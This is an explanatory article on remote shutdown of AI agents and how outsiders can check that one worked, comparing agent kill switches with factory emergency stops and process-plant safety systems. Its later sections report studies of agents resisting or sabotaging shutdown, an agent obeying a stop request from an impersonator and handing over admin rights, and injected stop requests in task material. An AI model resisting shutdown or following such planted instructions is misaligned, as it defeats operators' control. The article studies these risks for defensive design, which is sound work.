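# Remote shutdown of AI agents and how outsiders can verify it

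## What has to stop when an AI agent is shut down

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little human input between steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer mail and buy supplies. A kill switch is any mechanism that lets an authorised person halt an AI system whether or not the system cooperates. A remote shutdown is one ordered from somewhere other than where the system runs or acts. Nearly every agent shutdown is remote, because the model, the program around it and the accounts it uses are usually on different companies' computers.

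Heavy industry has had shutdown mechanisms for decades. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. On a factory machine, a single human action starts the emergency stop. AI has no settled equivalent. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI calls the AI version "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, tells Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial, since you can unplug a cable, and that a global one is close to impossible. Both answers are reasonable, and they differ because the difficulty depends on what exactly has to stop.

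### The parts of a running agent

An AI agent is built around a model, which is stored as a file of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to produce outputs is called inference. For large models, this happens on inference servers, which contain many specialised processors.

A model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text that may contain a request to use a tool, for instance to place an order. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This loop continues until the task is finished or something interrupts it. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar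 Perez (2026) concludes that closing a mail account or cutting the connection stops an agent's email whatever the model writes, because the model only requests the email and the program that holds the account sends it.

Four more parts matter for a shutdown. Tools are the functions the harness uses to reach other systems. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys, including time-limited access tokens, that let the harness use accounts on those systems. Sub-agents are agents that the first agent starts and gives part of its work. Scheduled jobs are instructions that a computer will carry out at a set time, even if the agent is no longer running.

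In an invented example, a manufacturing company uses an agent to handle its purchasing. The company is the operator, the party that runs the agent. It pays the developer, the company that trained the model, for access to the model on the developer's servers. It runs the harness on a machine rented from a cloud provider. The agent has accounts at four third-party services, which neither the developer nor the operator controls: a suppliers' marketplace, a bank, a mail provider and a freight-booking site. It has started two sub-agents in the same rented cloud, one to collect price quotes and one to follow up on late deliveries. It has also set up a scheduled job, a script that reorders packaging from a saved list every Monday morning without using the model.

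Suppose the agent starts ordering far more steel than the company needs, and someone wants to stop it. The developer can refuse to answer the agent's requests but doesn't control the company's bank account. The operator can halt the harness but can't cancel orders already placed in the marketplace. The cloud provider can switch off the rented machine, probably without knowing that it hosts an agent. Perez makes the general point that the developer, the deployer (here called the operator) and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down an agent built into enterprise software.

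### Switching off one part at a time

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. Halting the agent at only one of these leaves something running. The table shows what keeps running when each part of the purchasing agent is halted separately.

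| What someone switches off | Who controls it | What stays active |
|---|---|---|
| The weights: the developer deletes its stored file | The developer, and anyone else who holds a copy | Servers that have already loaded the model keep answering; other copies still work |
| Inference: the developer refuses the company's requests | The developer, and whoever runs its data centre | The harness carries out requests it has already received and may turn to another developer's model; the Monday order goes out |
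| The harness: the operator stops the main program | The operator, on the cloud provider's machine | Both sub-agents and the Monday order; the cloud may restart the program automatically |
| One credential: the bank cancels the agent's access | The service that issued it, often at the operator's request | Ordering, mail and freight booking; payments the bank has already accepted |
| One tool: the operator removes the ordering function | The operator | The agent may retry, or order by email instead |
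| The sub-agents: the operator stops both | The operator | The main agent, which can start new ones |
| The scheduled job: the operator deletes the Monday script | The operator, or the service that stores the schedule | Everything else |

The second and third rows have caused some confusion in public discussion. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that if one developer cuts off his access, his harness can call a second developer's model, then a third's, then a Chinese model. The harness is therefore the thing to stop, and since it can be 20 to 30 lines of code anywhere on the internet, he concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping it. His point about switching models is right and important, but his conclusion seems too strong for an agent like the purchasing one. A fresh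 copy of that agent's harness can't spend the company's money without the company's credentials. It also needs a model, which requires either an account with a developer or a set of weights and the hardware to run them. Nguyen's worry applies much better to an agent that has its own money, stolen credentials or a copied model.

Even the row that looks easiest, where the operator stops its own program, depends on software that often lacks a proper stop command. Many companies build their harnesses on ready-made frameworks, and *Airlock* (2026) compares several of them. The version of CrewAI it covers has time and iteration limits but no stop or cancel command. A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to each other, lets an operator cancel tasks only one at a time, and its documentation warns that success "is not guaranteed". Microsoft's AutoGen can cancel a run, but some kinds of tool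 call finish anyway.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) shows how a cancelled action can still happen. The same tool logic stopped cleanly in Python's asyncio but completed its effect in Node, where the framework's cancel signal can't interrupt work that has already begun. The paper also found a fault in human approval. When an agent starts two actions together and one needs a person's approval, the other should wait too. In all four framework designs that offered such an approval step, the other action completed before control returned to anyone who could have objected, so a faster human response would not have helped. These tests covered particular software versions, and the vendors can presumably fix these faults, but until they do, an operator could see "cancelled" on the screen while a payment still goes through.

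*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that stopping an agent may require intervention on each of its sub-agents. The order of the steps can also matter. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. If the purchasing agent had left behind such a script to keep orders flowing after a crash, killing the main program would trigger more orders. Lu proposes keeping a protected record of everything each agent starts, and disabling such triggers before stopping the agent. She is writing about test environments, where the evaluators own most of what the agent touches. The purchasing agent's operator owns much less, and its records will have gaps wherever the work passed into someone else's system.

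Cutting the electricity may avoid these problems when the agent runs on a known machine in a known building. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that United States authorities could not lawfully do this fast enough in an emergency. Finding the right building may be hard, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Perez adds that a power cut may corrupt the logs that investigators need afterwards. For the purchasing agent, it would also be far out of proportion, because the developer's data centre serves many other customers. The steel orders would also remain at the marketplace.

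### CSET's intervention levels

Feldgoise and colleagues sort these kill switches into intervention levels, which run from chips and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications networks that let an AI system act. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the parties with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order. An owner need not be the company that made or owns the AI system. In the purchasing example, the cloud provider, the bank and the electricity utility are all intervention owners, though none of them helped build the agent.

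Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. At the network level, an owner can temporarily block a single address or sever connections among many. At the infrastructure level, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Broad actions do more collateral damage, so the choice depends on the kind of incident. Against a malicious customer of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest filtering addresses, limiting access to the model, blocking harnesses or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped a contained environment without its deployer noticing may call for several broader measures at once and more coordination between owners.

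Anyone who issues a shutdown order then has to match what they know about the incident to a mechanism that would end it. The guide gives four questions for this:

- Where does the incident originate?
- What is the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will halt it?
- Who owns that mechanism, and how can one contact them?
- How will someone evaluate and verify the intervention?

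The steel orders show why the first question is harder than it sounds. The marketplace sees a customer's account placing large orders, the cloud provider sees a rented machine with normal traffic, and the developer sees requests from one customer among many. Only the company can easily connect the three, and perhaps nobody there is looking on a Sunday night. Once someone connects them, the second question has a fairly good answer. The company should freeze the marketplace account, stop the harness and both sub-agents, and delete the Monday script. It can leave the developer's model alone. The owners of the parts that have to stop are then the company and the marketplace, so an outsider who wanted the same result would need a working contact at each.

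It helps to know which level an action belongs to, because an order to the wrong owner achieves little. A government that told the developer to shut the model down would affect every customer of that model, and the Monday script would still run. CSET says in a footnote that its levels are only a rough guide, and they don't define a successful shutdown. The fourth question can't be answered without that definition.

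### Four claims that "it has been shut down" can make

A company that announces a shutdown may mean any of four things:

1. Users have no access. Customers who send requests to the model get no answer.
2. Inference has stopped. The servers in question no longer run the model for anyone, including the developer's own staff.
3. No copy runs elsewhere. Nobody is running the same weights, or a duplicate of the agent, on other machines.
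4. Effects already set in motion have ended. No pending order, payment, message or scheduled job can still go through because of what the agent did before the stop.

If the second claim is true, so is the first, at least for the servers the second claim covers. Otherwise, one claim can be true while another is false. A developer can close a model to the public but keep running it in its own laboratory, which makes the first claim true and the second false. It can also switch off every server it owns while somebody else runs a stolen copy. The fourth claim is largely independent of the others. The company could clear up everything its purchasing agent left behind while the model keeps serving thousands of other customers, or the developer could stop all inference while the steel is still on its way.

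Each claim therefore needs its own check. Some are easier than one might expect, because the verifier doesn't have to understand the agent. Lu points out that a verifier can find out whether a process is still running, or whether an agent has crossed a boundary, without being able to do the agent's task.

To check the first claim, an outsider needs little more than an account. They send requests and see whether the model responds, preferably from several accounts and through every company that resells access. This test doesn't show what happens inside the developer's buildings. Checking the second claim requires evidence from the servers, obtained either by inspection or through technical proof such as signed statements from the hardware. The claim also needs a stated scope, because "inference has stopped" could refer to one customer's requests, one data centre or every server the developer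 uses. A check of one data centre supports the claim only for that data centre.

The third claim is the hardest to verify because the checker has to rule something out on computers they may not know exist. Inspecting the developer's servers can't establish it. The checker would first need a reliable record of everyone who has ever held the weights, which is impossible to compile if the developer has published them for download.

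To verify the fourth, the checker has to look at the outside services. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines the signals that operators commonly accept as proof of a stop and what each one establishes. An acknowledged cancellation shows that some system accepted or attempted the cancellation. A process exit shows that one program ended. A revoked token shows that this token no longer works, but the agent may have used it earlier to create another token or to start a job that never checks it again. All three signals can be genuine while an action is still pending. In the purchasing example, the company could cancel the freight task, revoke the token and watch the harness exit, and the freight site might still turn a provisional reservation into a firm booking an hour later because the instruction was already in its queue.

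Zhu and Wang tested this in a small simulation. In three runs that only cancelled the task, or only withdrew the agent's authority at its source, an action scheduled earlier still took effect. In two runs that also placed a block at the receiving service, the service refused the action. No real outside company took part, so the runs illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs. They suggest that the fourth check has to happen at the bank, the marketplace and the freight site as well as on the company's own machine. Lu similarly lists checks for a verifier, who should look for running processes and pending tasks and confirm that the agent's access permissions are gone.

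This claim covers only what is still pending, so it doesn't mean that anyone has reversed what is already done. Stopping the agent doesn't send back steel that has arrived or recall an email that a supplier has read. Perez calls such completed effects the blind spot of stopping, because a halt at any of his six sites leaves them in place. Zhu and Wang also exclude them from what their method certifies.

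A check under their method can end in one of three verdicts: the old authority can no longer cause anything new, something is still live, or the evidence is insufficient. A missing reply never counts as success, however long the checker waits. If the freight site offers no way to inspect its queue, no way to block the agent's earlier instructions and no expiry date for them, the verdict on the fourth claim is "indeterminate", even though the company may well have stopped everything.

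## The emergency stop on a factory machine

A checker can reach the verdict "indeterminate" on the purchasing agent partly because nobody agreed in advance what stopping it should achieve. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) settled that question for factory machines in 1996, when it published the first edition of its emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850. The current edition, the third, is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), which has been under periodical review since October 2025.

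ISO defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts, intended to avert or reduce hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. The standard applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Some AI agents would fall under the second exception. If an agent's main danger is that it might publish a confidential file, a stop button adds little, because the harm is complete as soon as the file is published. An emergency stop suits the purchasing agent better, because it sends orders one after another and stopping it at any point prevents the rest.

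### What ISO 13850 requires

A single human action has to trigger the stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), a second edition that has since been superseded, permits controls that include mushroom-shaped pushbuttons, ropes, handles and, for some applications, foot pedals. They have to be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and within easy reach of the operator and anyone else who might need them. ISO 13850 sets no maximum distance between buttons, but standards for particular kinds of machine do. According to Leuze's *E-Stop*, a manufacturer's summary of the rules, nobody at a packaging machine should have to walk more than 5 metres to reach one.

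The ISO standard requires designers to build the emergency stop so that a person can decide to press the button without considering the effects. This may be the standard's most demanding clause, because the designer has to work out beforehand what a sudden stop would do at any point in the machine's cycle. Once someone presses the button, the stop must end the dangerous movement without creating new hazards or needing further human help.

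The emergency stop must be available at all times, in every operating mode, and it must override everything else the machine is doing. It must not interfere with other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people, so some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running. One of ISO's examples is the magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place by magnetism. If the emergency stop cut the power to an electromagnetic chuck while the workpiece was still spinning, the piece could fly off.

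The 2006 edition requires the button to latch mechanically, so that it stays in and the stop command continues after the person lets go. It also requires "direct opening action", meaning the button's movement forces the electrical contacts apart without relying on a spring. If the device develops a fault, producing the stop command takes priority over maintaining it.

No start command may work on the stopped operations until a person deliberately resets the device. The reset only permits a restart, and someone must then start the machine separately. The 2006 edition allows the reset only at the place where someone triggered the stop. If the control is a long rope, ISO wants the instructions to require inspecting its whole length before the reset, to find out why somebody pulled it.

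Span of control is ISO's term for the section of machinery that a stop device controls. By default it covers the whole machine, but designers may divide the machine into several spans where stopping everything would create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Spans may overlap, but each must be clearly defined, and people must be able to identify which one a stop device controls. When setting the boundaries, designers have to consider how much of the machine is visible and whether people could recognise a hazard, for instance by sight, noise or smell.

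Manufacturers must not use an emergency stop in place of other safeguards, such as a cover over a blade. ISO classes it as a complementary protective measure, and Leuze ranks it below technical protection and changes to the machine's construction, because it works only if a person triggers it.

An outside inspector can check much of this by hand, without reading the machine's software or taking the manufacturer's word. They can press the button mid-cycle, let go, try to start the machine, then reset it and see whether it stays still.

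### Stop categories

The companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It distinguishes three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop with the power still on, then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

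An emergency stop may use category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. Category 1 exists because cutting the power isn't always the quickest or safest way to stop a machine. A heavy spinning part may stop sooner if its motor brakes it, which requires power. Category 2 can be used for ordinary stops but not emergency stops.

"Power" here means power to the machine's actuators, the motors and cylinders that produce motion, so the control electronics can stay on. Leuze distinguishes an emergency stop, which safely ends a dangerous movement, from an "E-Off", which safely shuts off a flow of energy. Neither guarantees the other. For example, if someone shuts off the compressed air to a vertical axis that has no brake, gravity can still pull the axis down.

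### Applying the requirements to an AI agent

The EU AI Act already calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure on high-risk AI systems, so the table shows how much of the machine standard would transfer to an agent like the purchasing one.

| ISO requirement | What it would demand of an agent | Does it carry over? | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human action | One command halts the harness, sub-agents and scheduled jobs and withdraws the credentials | Partly | The operator can automate its own part, but outside services may each need a separate request |
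| Within reach of anyone who might need it | People who see the harm can trigger the stop | Poorly | A stop that everyone can reach over a network is also open to attackers |
| No need to weigh the effects | The operator works out beforehand what a stop does to each tool | Partly | Agents combine tools in ways nobody planned |
| Available at all times | The stop works at night, under heavy load and when the agent has crashed | Yes, at a cost | Withdrawing access depends on other companies' systems being up |
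| Overrides all other functions | No retry, queue or unfinished task delays the stop | Yes, if the control sits outside the model | Some frameworks let certain tool calls finish anyway |
| Leaves other protection working | Logs, fraud checks and security monitoring continue | Yes | Switching off the whole server may stop them too |
| Lasts until a person resets it | Nothing restarts the agent automatically, and cancelled credentials stay cancelled | Yes | The cloud may restart a stopped program |
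| The reset does not restart the machine | Someone restores access, then separately starts the agent | Yes | Queued tasks may run as soon as access returns |
| Clear span of control | The stop's description lists every program, account and service it covers | Partly | The agent may start new programs after someone has written the list |
| Supplement to other safeguards | Spending limits, narrow permissions and approvals come first | Yes | Nothing technical, though companies may lean on the switch because it is cheaper |

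The requirements on latching and reset transfer best. Cancelling an agent's access token has much the same effect as latching the button. Once the bank has cancelled the token, a restarted harness can't use it to pay anyone, and a person has to arrange a new one. This works only if the agent hasn't used the old token to create another, a risk Zhu and Wang warned about. ISO's rule about inspecting the rope before resetting it also has a useful equivalent: before anyone issues a new token, somebody should check the pending tasks at the bank, the marketplace and the freight site. Unfortunately, there is no single place to see them all.

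A stop for an AI agent also supplements other safeguards rather than replacing them, and people seem to forget this point most easily when they talk about kill switches. Perez cites the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard catalogue of software risks. It ranks "excessive agency", meaning more permission or autonomy than the task needs, among the leading risks of applications built on language models. It recommends narrow permissions and human approval before consequential actions. As Perez notes, neither halts a system that is already running, so a stop is still necessary, but both limit how much depends on it. If the purchasing agent couldn't order more than a month's supply of steel without approval, a mistake on a Sunday night would cost far less, even if nobody noticed until Monday.

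The rows marked partial mostly fail where the agent's work passes to another company. The exception is the clause about not weighing the effects, which is mostly a problem for the operator's own designers. The example of a payment shows how much work they would have to do to meet it.

### Stopping the purchasing agent mid-payment

Suppose someone at the company discovers the excess steel orders while the agent is paying a supplier's $50,000 deposit. Applying the stop categories here requires deciding what corresponds to power. A machine's emergency stop removes power from the parts that produce motion. An agent produces effects through its tools and the credentials that let the harness use them, while the model is more like the machine's controller. Switching off inference is therefore a poor version of category 0, because the tools can still run after the model stops. Cancelling every credential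 at once would be a closer match.

| When the stop arrives | Inference goes off | Every credential goes at once (category 0) | Controlled stop, then credentials go (category 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model asks for the payment | No payment | No payment | No payment |
| The model has asked, but the harness hasn't sent the instruction | The harness sends it | The bank refuses it | The harness drops it |
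| The harness has sent it, and the bank hasn't replied | The payment may go through | The payment may go through, and the harness can no longer ask | The harness waits briefly for the reply and cancels if the bank allows it |
| The bank has accepted it | The payment goes through | The payment goes through, and the marketplace may never hear of it | The harness records it and requests a recall, or leaves that to a person |

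Cancelling everything at once doesn't require the harness to cooperate. But as the third row shows, the company may not know whether it has paid, and an agent restarted later with incomplete records might pay again.

A controlled stop avoids this but requires a choice between finishing the payment and reversing it. If the payment is part of the fault, as it is here, finishing it means paying a deposit on steel nobody wants. If the fault lies elsewhere, say in the freight bookings, finishing a correct payment is probably better, and reversing it could upset a supplier for no reason. A reversal is also a new action that needs a working credential. The bank may refuse it, and the supplier may already have started cutting the steel.

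The person pressing the button can't be expected to decide how to handle unfinished work, and under ISO's rule they shouldn't have to. The operator would have to decide in advance for each tool. The shutdown could drop unsent emails and cancel provisional freight bookings. For the bank, a sensible default might be to send no new instructions, check the status of those already sent, cancel any the bank still allows it to cancel, and give a person a list of the rest. After a fixed time, perhaps thirty seconds, the shutdown should revoke the credentials even if this work is unfinished. Without that limit, the controlled stop could go on indefinitely and would no longer be category 1.

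Ordinary software with fixed steps should run this procedure, not the model, because a kill switch has to work whether or not the system cooperates. Cancelling the credentials immediately seems right for an agent that someone has hijacked, since a compromised harness could do a lot of damage in thirty seconds. For an agent that has merely bought too much steel, the uncertain payment is probably the bigger problem. A company that wants only one button could have the bank enforce the first step by refusing any new payment from the moment someone presses it, while still answering questions about old ones. The harness would then have thirty seconds to tidy up but would be unable to spend money.

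Under category 2, the agent would pause and its credentials would remain valid. This suits an agent that is waiting for someone to approve an order, but it makes a weak emergency stop, because anything that resumes the harness, such as an automatic restart, would let the agent use its accounts again. An outsider examining a company's claimed kill switch should therefore ask whether it ends by withdrawing access or only pauses the program, since the two could look the same on a dashboard.

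### Someone has to notice and press the button

ISO's rules are written for a person who can see, hear or smell that something is wrong and who has a button nearby. When an agent orders too much steel, the evidence is a row on a marketplace screen, and the person who sees it may work for the supplier and be unable to stop the agent. Software can help detect such problems. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most of an agent's violations three to four steps before they occurred. Someone still has to act on the alert, unless the company lets the monitor trigger the stop itself, which would no longer be an emergency stop in ISO's sense.

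People may not press an emergency stop even when the hazard is visible and the button is marked. Perez describes an accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, on 27 February 2026. Just before 5 a.m., a man fell at the foot of an escalator. The steps trapped him, and his shirt began to choke him. Camera footage shows other riders passing him for over twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

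Nothing in this account suggests that the button was faulty, so an inspector who had tested it the day before might well have passed it. Pressing it required no permission or expertise. One accident can't show how often this happens, and Perez also cites research on public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten. The case is useful because some riders tried to help and still didn't use the stop. For an emergency stop to work, the button has to function and people have to connect what they are seeing with it.

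This connection is much harder to make for the purchasing agent. An accountant who finds a strange invoice has to suspect the agent rather than a colleague, know that a stop exists, find it, and feel entitled to use it on a system that may be saving the company a lot of money. Perez notes that even people whose job is to watch an automated system tend to defer to it when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when the process rarely needs them. An inspector who only tests the switch would miss these problems, and would learn more by planting a harmless but suspicious order without warning and measuring how long it takes somebody to stop the agent.

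The opposite error is to stop something without good reason. Perez observes that an unwarranted stop can injure people riding an escalator. In a factory, a person has to be at the machine to press the stop button, which prevents most strangers from using it. A remote stop lacks that protection. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) also planted unauthorised stop requests in material that agents read during their tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in response to 26 of the 32 requests, and Anthropic's Fable 5 in response to one.

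A remote stop therefore needs some way to check who is asking, and each check slows down the people who have good reason to ask. ISO's overlapping spans of control suggest a compromise. Any employee could freeze new orders, which does little harm if they are wrong, while cancelling all the credentials would require a login that only a few people have. At least one of those people would need to be available at any hour, including nights and weekends.

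### One place and one power supply

A factory can extend an emergency stop over several machines. In the arrangement Leuze describes, each machine's controls send a stop signal to a central control and can receive one from it, and the central control determines which machines respond to which button. The purchasing agent would need something similar among the company, the cloud provider and the four outside services. The message could be very simple, but getting every party to act on it would be difficult. A factory usually has one owner who can make every machine respond, whereas the bank has no obvious reason to accept a stop signal from a steel marketplace and good reason to worry about false ones.

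ISO also treats the span of control as a "predetermined section" of the machinery. A press doesn't gain parts during a shift, but an agent can start another sub-agent within seconds, so a list of what the stop covers is accurate only when it is compiled. The protected record of everything an agent starts, which Lu proposed for test environments, would help the operator keep its own part of the list current, but it wouldn't include what the freight site had started on the agent's behalf.

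Removing power does not always end the danger, even for machines. With the magnetic chuck and the unbraked axis, it can create a hazard. ISO relies instead on the designer being able to find out what the machine will do when it loses power and to provide a safe state for it, for example by fitting a brake. The axis can also fall only a limited distance, whereas an agent's safe state depends partly on people and companies that have already acted on its messages, and the operator may not know who they are. The best the operator can do may be to stop anything further from leaving its own systems and to have the receiving services block what is still pending.

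### A machine that does not act against its own stop

Designers of emergency stops have never had to allow for a machine that tries to keep itself running. Perez writes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and act to defeat it. According to Financial Express, Knecht, Schaller and colleagues found in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that AI agents in controlled experiments interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments.

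Other results point to much lower rates in ordinary work. Biyani and colleagues sent stop requests to seven current models while they were working on tasks from three sets of coding and computer tasks. The models failed to comply with 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of requests on the three sets, and the highest rate for any one model on a whole set was 11.7%. In these tests, the models could check whether a request was genuine. When they couldn't, the rates mostly rose, and one model failed to comply with 47.5% of requests on one set.

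Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from such figures. The highest figures Perez reports come from Schlatter and colleagues, who tested thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of those models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe, and questions whether the existing evidence supports the second claim. Perez also cautions that the test situations are stylised, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often models resist shutdown in real use.

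This dispute has limited bearing on the design of a stop, because even a failure rate of 3.6%, about one request in 28, is a good reason not to build an emergency stop that relies on a request to the model. Under ISO's rule on direct opening action, the force of the hand on the button moves the contacts apart directly. An operator comes closest to this with an AI agent by cancelling its credentials and ending its processes from an account the agent can't use. Perez likewise concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

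An outsider can also test this without predicting how the model will behave. The inspector takes a copy of the purchasing agent's credentials and tries to use them to edit the stop script, change the cloud's restart settings or issue a new bank token. If any attempt succeeds, the agent could do the same, so the stop works only as long as the agent doesn't.

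## Shutdown systems in process plants and on wirelessly controlled machines

Refineries and chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, which measure the process and shut it down automatically when a reading crosses a fixed limit. These plants can't depend only on an emergency stop that a person has to press, because the pressure in a vessel may become dangerous within seconds and nobody can see it from outside. The standard IEC 61508 sets out how to build and run electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industry.

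### Sensor, logic and valve

Each shutdown function has three parts. If a vessel must never exceed 20 bar, for example, a sensor measures the pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with the limit, and a shutdown valve cuts off the inflow. Usually an electric current holds the valve open against a spring, and the logic unit closes the valve by switching the current off. A cut cable or a power failure therefore also closes it. According to Perez, this design is the dominant practice in the industry, though IEC 61511 doesn't require it.

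The vessel already has ordinary controls, with their own sensor, computer and valve, that keep the pressure steady. IEC 61511 calls for the shutdown function to be separate from these controls, because a fault in them may be causing the pressure to rise. If both used one sensor and it stuck at 15 bar, the controls would keep feeding the vessel and the shutdown function would not trigger.

The purchasing agent could have a similar arrangement. The sensor would be a small program that counts steel orders, the logic would be a fixed weekly limit, and the valve would be a block on payments at the bank. The program should read order confirmations from the marketplace rather than the harness's log, which would be wrong if the harness lost track of its orders. It should also run under a different cloud account, with credentials the agent can't use.

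The logic unit is a computer, so it can be attacked. Perez recounts that in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malware built to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally pushed the controllers into a failed-safe state, which shut the plant down.

Plants also have alarms that rely on a human operator to interpret them correctly and respond. At DuPont's La Porte facility in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, but the staff attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate. A release of toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers. Similarly, an accountant who has dismissed ten harmless alerts about duplicate invoices could easily assume that the steel alert is harmless too.

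### Shutting down in the right order

Cutting power to a whole plant can cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent. If the material in a reactor gives off heat, it may need cooling for some time after the feed stops, and the reaction can run out of control if the cooling pumps lose power. The shutdown therefore has to follow a sequence: close the feed, keep the cooling on, and release pressure if necessary. Perez notes that when a United States court halts work at a site because of an imminent danger, its order must allow the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown to stay.

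A stopped system also has to stay stopped. In July 2013, a freight train loaded with crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

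*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's new machinery law, has rules against this sort of failure. A stopped part must not drift in a way that creates a risk. Machines must have switches that isolate them from every energy source, and operators must be able to lock the switch off if they can't check, from every point they have access to, that the energy is still off. A person who stops an AI agent remotely can never make that kind of check. A cancelled credential, which already acts as a latched button, can also serve as the lock.

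Perez compares the process plant with an escalator, a railway and an AI agent, and asks the same four questions about each:

| | Escalator | Process plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stop is possible? | A button, with an immediate and generally safe stop | Layers of protection that act in order; an abrupt stop is dangerous | Alarms, brakes and signals across the network, which people must coordinate | Several partial stops; effects elsewhere persist |
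| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Passengers can raise an alarm; drivers and controllers check it or act themselves | Developer, operator and infrastructure company each stop a part; nobody has authority over the whole |
| What evidence justifies a stop? | A hazard people can see | Limits that standards and licences set in advance | Triggers in the rulebook for each role | Mostly the company's own judgement, and the system may corrupt the evidence |
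| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Certified experts and officials | Passengers and staff | Developer, operator and user each know a part |

Perez doesn't mean the columns as a simple ranking. The plant is hard to stop because of what is happening inside it, while the railway is hard to stop because halting one train affects those behind it. An agent can pose both difficulties at once, and it may also resist being stopped.

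The row on evidence is probably the easiest to improve. An operator can set limits on spending or order volume before switching the agent on, as a plant does for pressure, so that nobody has to argue later about whether the orders look excessive. The row on authority also has a partial precedent. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. A company could adopt the same rule for its agents without waiting for a law.

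### How likely the stop is to fail

People notice faults in equipment they use every day, but a shutdown valve may stand open for years. If it has rusted in place, nobody finds out without a test until the pressure rises and the valve fails to close. Plants therefore run proof tests, which exercise the shutdown function at regular intervals to find hidden faults. Engineers then estimate the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function doesn't work when the plant needs it.

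For a single channel, meaning one sensor, one logic unit and one valve without backup, the estimate is short. Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous faults per hour and T the number of hours between proof tests. Just after a complete test, the chance of a hidden fault is zero. After t hours it has grown to about λt, and just before the next test it is about λT. The average over the interval is half of that:

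average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

The approximation assumes that λT is small, that each test finds every fault, and that staff repair those faults immediately.

If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one such fault in about 57 years, and the valve is tested every year (8,760 hours), the probability that the stop fails on demand is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, which is about 0.009, or roughly one demand in 114. Testing the same valve only every five years raises the probability to about 0.044, or one demand in 23.

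IEC 61508 sorts these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, SIL 1 covers probabilities from 0.01 up to 0.1, and SIL 2 covers those from 0.001 up to 0.01. SIL 3 and SIL 4 are each ten times stricter than the level before.

| Testing of the single channel | Average probability of failure on demand | Range it falls in |
|---|---|---|
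| Complete test every year | 0.009 | SIL 2, narrowly |
| Complete test every five years | 0.044 | SIL 1 |
| Yearly test that finds 90% of faults, over 20 years | 0.025 | SIL 1 |

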